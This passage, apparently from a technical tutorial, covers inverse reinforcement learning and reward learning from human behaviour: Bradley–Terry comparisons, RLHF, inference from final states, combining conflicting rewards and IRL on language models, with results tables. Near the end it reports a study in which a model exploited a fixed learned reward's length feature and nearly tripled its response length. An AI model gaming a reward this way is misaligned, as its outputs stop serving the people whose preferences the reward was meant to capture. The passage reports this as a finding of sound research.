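where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. With weights of (2.20, −2.20), someone who sees one journey end at the goal and another end at the hazard prefers the first 98.8% of the time.

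The sum over all possible trajectories has disappeared, so fitting a reward to comparisons needs neither a backward pass nor any knowledge of the dynamics. The gradient keeps its form. For a linear reward, let φ(w) be the feature totals of the preferred trajectory, φ(l) those of the rejected one, and P the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Then

∇ log P = φ(w) − [Pφ(w) + (1 − P)φ(l)].

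As in MCEIRL, this is what the person chose minus what the model expected, with two options in place of every trajectory.

This account of demonstrations has the same problem with uncertain outcomes as MaxEnt IRL, because it models the traveller as choosing among whole trajectories, which lets them choose a shortcut along with its lucky outcome. A lucky shortcut has the same reward as the safe route and must be equally likely, so the model can never predict that more than half of the travellers take the safe route.

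In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this problem. Its options are single actions, and the person judges each by its Q-value. The variant uses ordinary optimal Q-values, as Bayesian IRL does. Replacing these with soft Q-values gives MCEIRL's choice rule.

Chance causes less trouble for comparisons because the person sees how both journeys ended. But people may judge the decision instead of the result. A safe journey and a lucky shortcut both end at the goal, so the model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but many people would choose the safe journey because they think the shortcut was reckless. If the reward also had a feature for taking the shortcut, the program would learn that people dislike the shortcut itself, and would keep avoiding it even after someone removed the hazard.

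### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of comparisons is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, set out the usual procedure. It starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate responses that people have written. People then see a prompt x with two responses and choose one. The reward r(x, y) is a neural network, and training maximises the average of

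log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

| | MCEIRL | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|
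| What people supply | Recordings of their own actions | Choices between two responses |
| Who produced the behaviour in the data | The demonstrator | Usually the language model |
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum of known features | Neural network |
| Fitting the reward | Maximum likelihood, solving the decision problem again after each update | Maximum likelihood, with no planning |
| Using the reward | Plan with it, or keep the fitted policy | Train the language model on it, with a penalty for moving too far |

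The exponential rule appears twice in RLHF. It is an assumption about the people who compare responses, and it also describes the trained model, since the policy that maximises the objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

If π_ref gave every response the same probability and β were 1, this would be MCEIRL's distribution over trajectories. MCEIRL uses that distribution to describe how a person behaves, whereas RLHF's designers add the penalty to make a machine follow it.

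RLHF also leaves part of the reward undetermined. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change how the responses compare, just as potential shaping doesn't change the demonstrations. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the model cannot choose its prompts.

Writers disagree about whether a demonstration is feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses the term broadly and covers IRL from demonstrations. In a narrower sense, feedback means only a judgement of something the learner produced. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes IRL from RLHF because IRL learns from demonstrations and RLHF from paired preferences. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists demonstrations and preferences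 as separate kinds of supervision.

MCEIRL is typical because it gets from human behaviour to a reward by the same steps as algorithms that learn from people's judgements. It does not learn from feedback in the narrower sense, because the taxi drivers in Pittsburgh were not responding to anything a program did. Judgements can correct mistakes that no demonstrator would ever make, although demonstrations have the advantage that they can show good behaviour the learner has never produced.

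### Learning from one final state

A method can keep MCEIRL's model of the person and change only what it observes. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, the method that Shah and colleagues built on the exact gradient, sees just the state in which someone has left their surroundings. The probability of that state is a sum over every past that could have produced it:

p(final state | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all trajectories τ that end in that state.

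The method looks for the weights that make this probability highest, with a prior that favours small weights.

A final state usually gives less information than a full recording. In the two-route example, suppose one hypothesis is that the traveller takes the safe route with probability 0.9, and another is that they choose at random. Seeing the traveller take the safe route favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1.8, but seeing only that they ended at the goal favours it by a factor of just 1.27, because the shortcut may also have led there. A traveller at the hazard must have taken the shortcut, so in that case the final state gives as much information as the whole journey.

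Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids where a person called Alice had acted before a robot arrived. The robot had an incomplete instruction, such as to go to the purple door. It added the inferred reward to the reward for following the instruction, because the inferred reward alone would often favour leaving everything as it was. They compared this robot with three others. One followed only the instruction, another was also penalised for any change to the features of the room, and the last was penalised for making other states harder to reach.

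| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when told to | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
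| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when not told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, the robot with a penalty for any change immediately broke the train, which kept it from moving. In the apple test, the basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived, so the method inferred that she wanted apples in it. In the battery tests, one battery was gone and the train was still running, so the method inferred that using batteries was acceptable, whereas both penalties counted battery use as damage.

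In the last test, the method failed when the robot was given Alice's starting position. No sensible path from there to her goal went near the vase, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The inferred weight on broken vases was therefore close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase. When Shah and colleagues instead specified only that Alice could have started anywhere, the robot avoided the vase. From some of those starting points, her shortest path went through the vase, so the fact that it was intact was evidence that she cared about it.

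The method also has to assume how long Alice had been acting. If the assumed time is too short, almost any reward could explain the few actions she took. If it is too long, the method still infers what to avoid but underestimates how much she cared about her tasks, since someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. It also misses preferences that did not lead people to change their surroundings. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the air but did not put there.

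### Combining rewards that conflict

Each kind of behaviour gives a probability for the same reward, so a program can combine several kinds by multiplying the probabilities. This works if every model of the person is right and the observations are independent of each other once we know the reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask what to do when the sources conflict, as when someone says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. Every possible reward makes either her statement or her choice of cake very unlikely, so multiplying the probabilities can give a meaningless answer.

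Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) starts from the two conflicting reward functions and mixes the behaviour they lead to. It picks a random fraction b, simulates a set of trajectories in which that fraction comes from someone with the first reward and the rest from someone with the second, and runs MCEIRL on the whole set. Repeating this gives a range of possible rewards.

MCEIRL is useful here because it matches feature expectations. If the two original rewards lead to feature expectations μ₁ and μ₂, every reward that MIRD produces leads to αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ for some α between 0 and 1. Under the true weights θ*, the return is then

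α θ*·μ₁ + (1 − α) θ*·μ₂,

which cannot be lower than the smaller of θ*·μ₁ and θ*·μ₂. Acting on any of these rewards is therefore never worse than acting on the worse of the two original ones. The guarantee assumes that the machine also follows the soft policy, with the same rationality parameter that MCEIRL used.

A simulated kitchen shows the drawback. One reward gives 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both need dough, while pasta uses the flour directly. A cautious robot should keep its options open until it learns more. With MIRD, the robot makes dough, since neither reward would lead it to make pasta. If each source was wrong about its favourite food and the person wants only pasta, the robot has already used up the flour. A variant of MIRD mixes the two rewards feature by feature, which allows for that possibility, so the robot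 saves the flour. But if the person did want cake or toast, the robot would have waited unnecessarily. The right choice depends on how the sources went wrong, which the robot can't determine from the two rewards.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

A good written answer to a question is also a demonstration. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word, which is added to the end of the text to give the next state. As Wulfmeier and colleagues note, these dynamics are deterministic, so causal and ordinary entropy are equal. The dynamics are also known exactly, which is rare elsewhere, but there are far too many possible texts to run a backward pass over all of them. In a conversation, the dynamics are no longer deterministic, because the next state also includes the user's reply.

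Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* gives the usual argument for learning a reward instead. A model that only copies its training examples can drift into text unlike them, and bounds on its loss grow with the square of the text's length. A learned reward can still guide the model when it drifts.

IRL has that advantage over supervised fine-tuning only if it adds something, such as a limit on the reward or practice on text that the model wrote itself. As Cao and colleagues' formula showed, an unrestricted reward can produce any policy that gives every action a positive probability. So if the reward can be any function of the text and the next token, maximum-likelihood IRL chooses the same policy as supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, without discounting, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent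 to a form of IRL and implicitly learns a reward for every token.

Wulfmeier and colleagues added a penalty. With a discount factor γ, their method minimises the average of

−log π(a | s) + λ[V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′)]²

over the demonstrations. The expression in square brackets is the reward from Cao and colleagues' formula, so the penalty favours small rewards. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, it gave slightly better results in summarising, translation and mathematics, and more varied text. They also tested whether the implied reward measured quality, using a version that trained partly on the model's own text. In summarising, its rank correlation with a standard quality score was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics it was only 0.17.

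Li and colleagues instead had the model generate its own answers during training, and raised the reward of the demonstrated answers relative to the generated ones. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and their method raised its average score on six benchmarks slightly, from 59.48% to 61.03%. An earlier self-play method, which they show is a special case of theirs, reached 61.02%, so their extension added almost nothing.

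### Hidden reasoning and named features

The gains were larger in 2025, on tasks with incomplete demonstrations. For example, a problem may come with an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. A model that reasons before answering could reach that answer in many ways, and the likelihood of the answer is a sum over all of them. Learning from a single final state poses the same problem, because the actions that led to that state are hidden.

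*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum by learning a reward for answers alone. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer, and the critic compares it with an expert's answer and either picks which is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns reward when the critic picks the policy's answer. The method starts from a gradient of the same form as MCEIRL's, the gradient of the reward on expert answers minus its gradient on the policy's answers.

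| Task | Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | Learned critic | Trained with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to an expert's | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

The checker in the last column is a program that tests whether an answer is correct. No such program exists for poetry, so GPT-5 judged the poems. These results show that demonstrations can train reasoning even when nobody has written the reasoning down. They do not show that IRL beats imitation in general, because supervised fine-tuning had only the answers to copy, while the learned critic let the model practise reasoning. Two papers from 2026 continue in this direction. *rePIRL* uses IRL to learn rewards for individual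 reasoning steps, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* learns a reward from reference answers without a checker.

A critic of this kind is hard to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) returns to something closer to MCEIRL's short list of features. It describes each response by eight numbers covering its helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is a demonstration.

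With 4,000 demonstrations and a 3-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning produced responses that beat the original model's 79.0% of the time, excluding ties. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. Training on the learned reward alone gave only 72.1%, so it worked better as an addition to supervised fine-tuning than as a replacement for it.

The study also compared learning a reward once and then optimising it with refitting the reward as the model changed. The table gives the win rates after supervised fine-tuning:

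| Features | Reward learned once | Reward refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Eight, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |

When length was one of its features, the classifier learned to treat longer responses as more like demonstrations. The model exploited this when the reward stayed fixed, and its average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Refitting the reward kept the average near 648. MCEIRL makes a similar correction during fitting, because it recomputes the policy after every change to the weights.

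GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments, and no people wrote any for this study. Another language model judged the results. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths.
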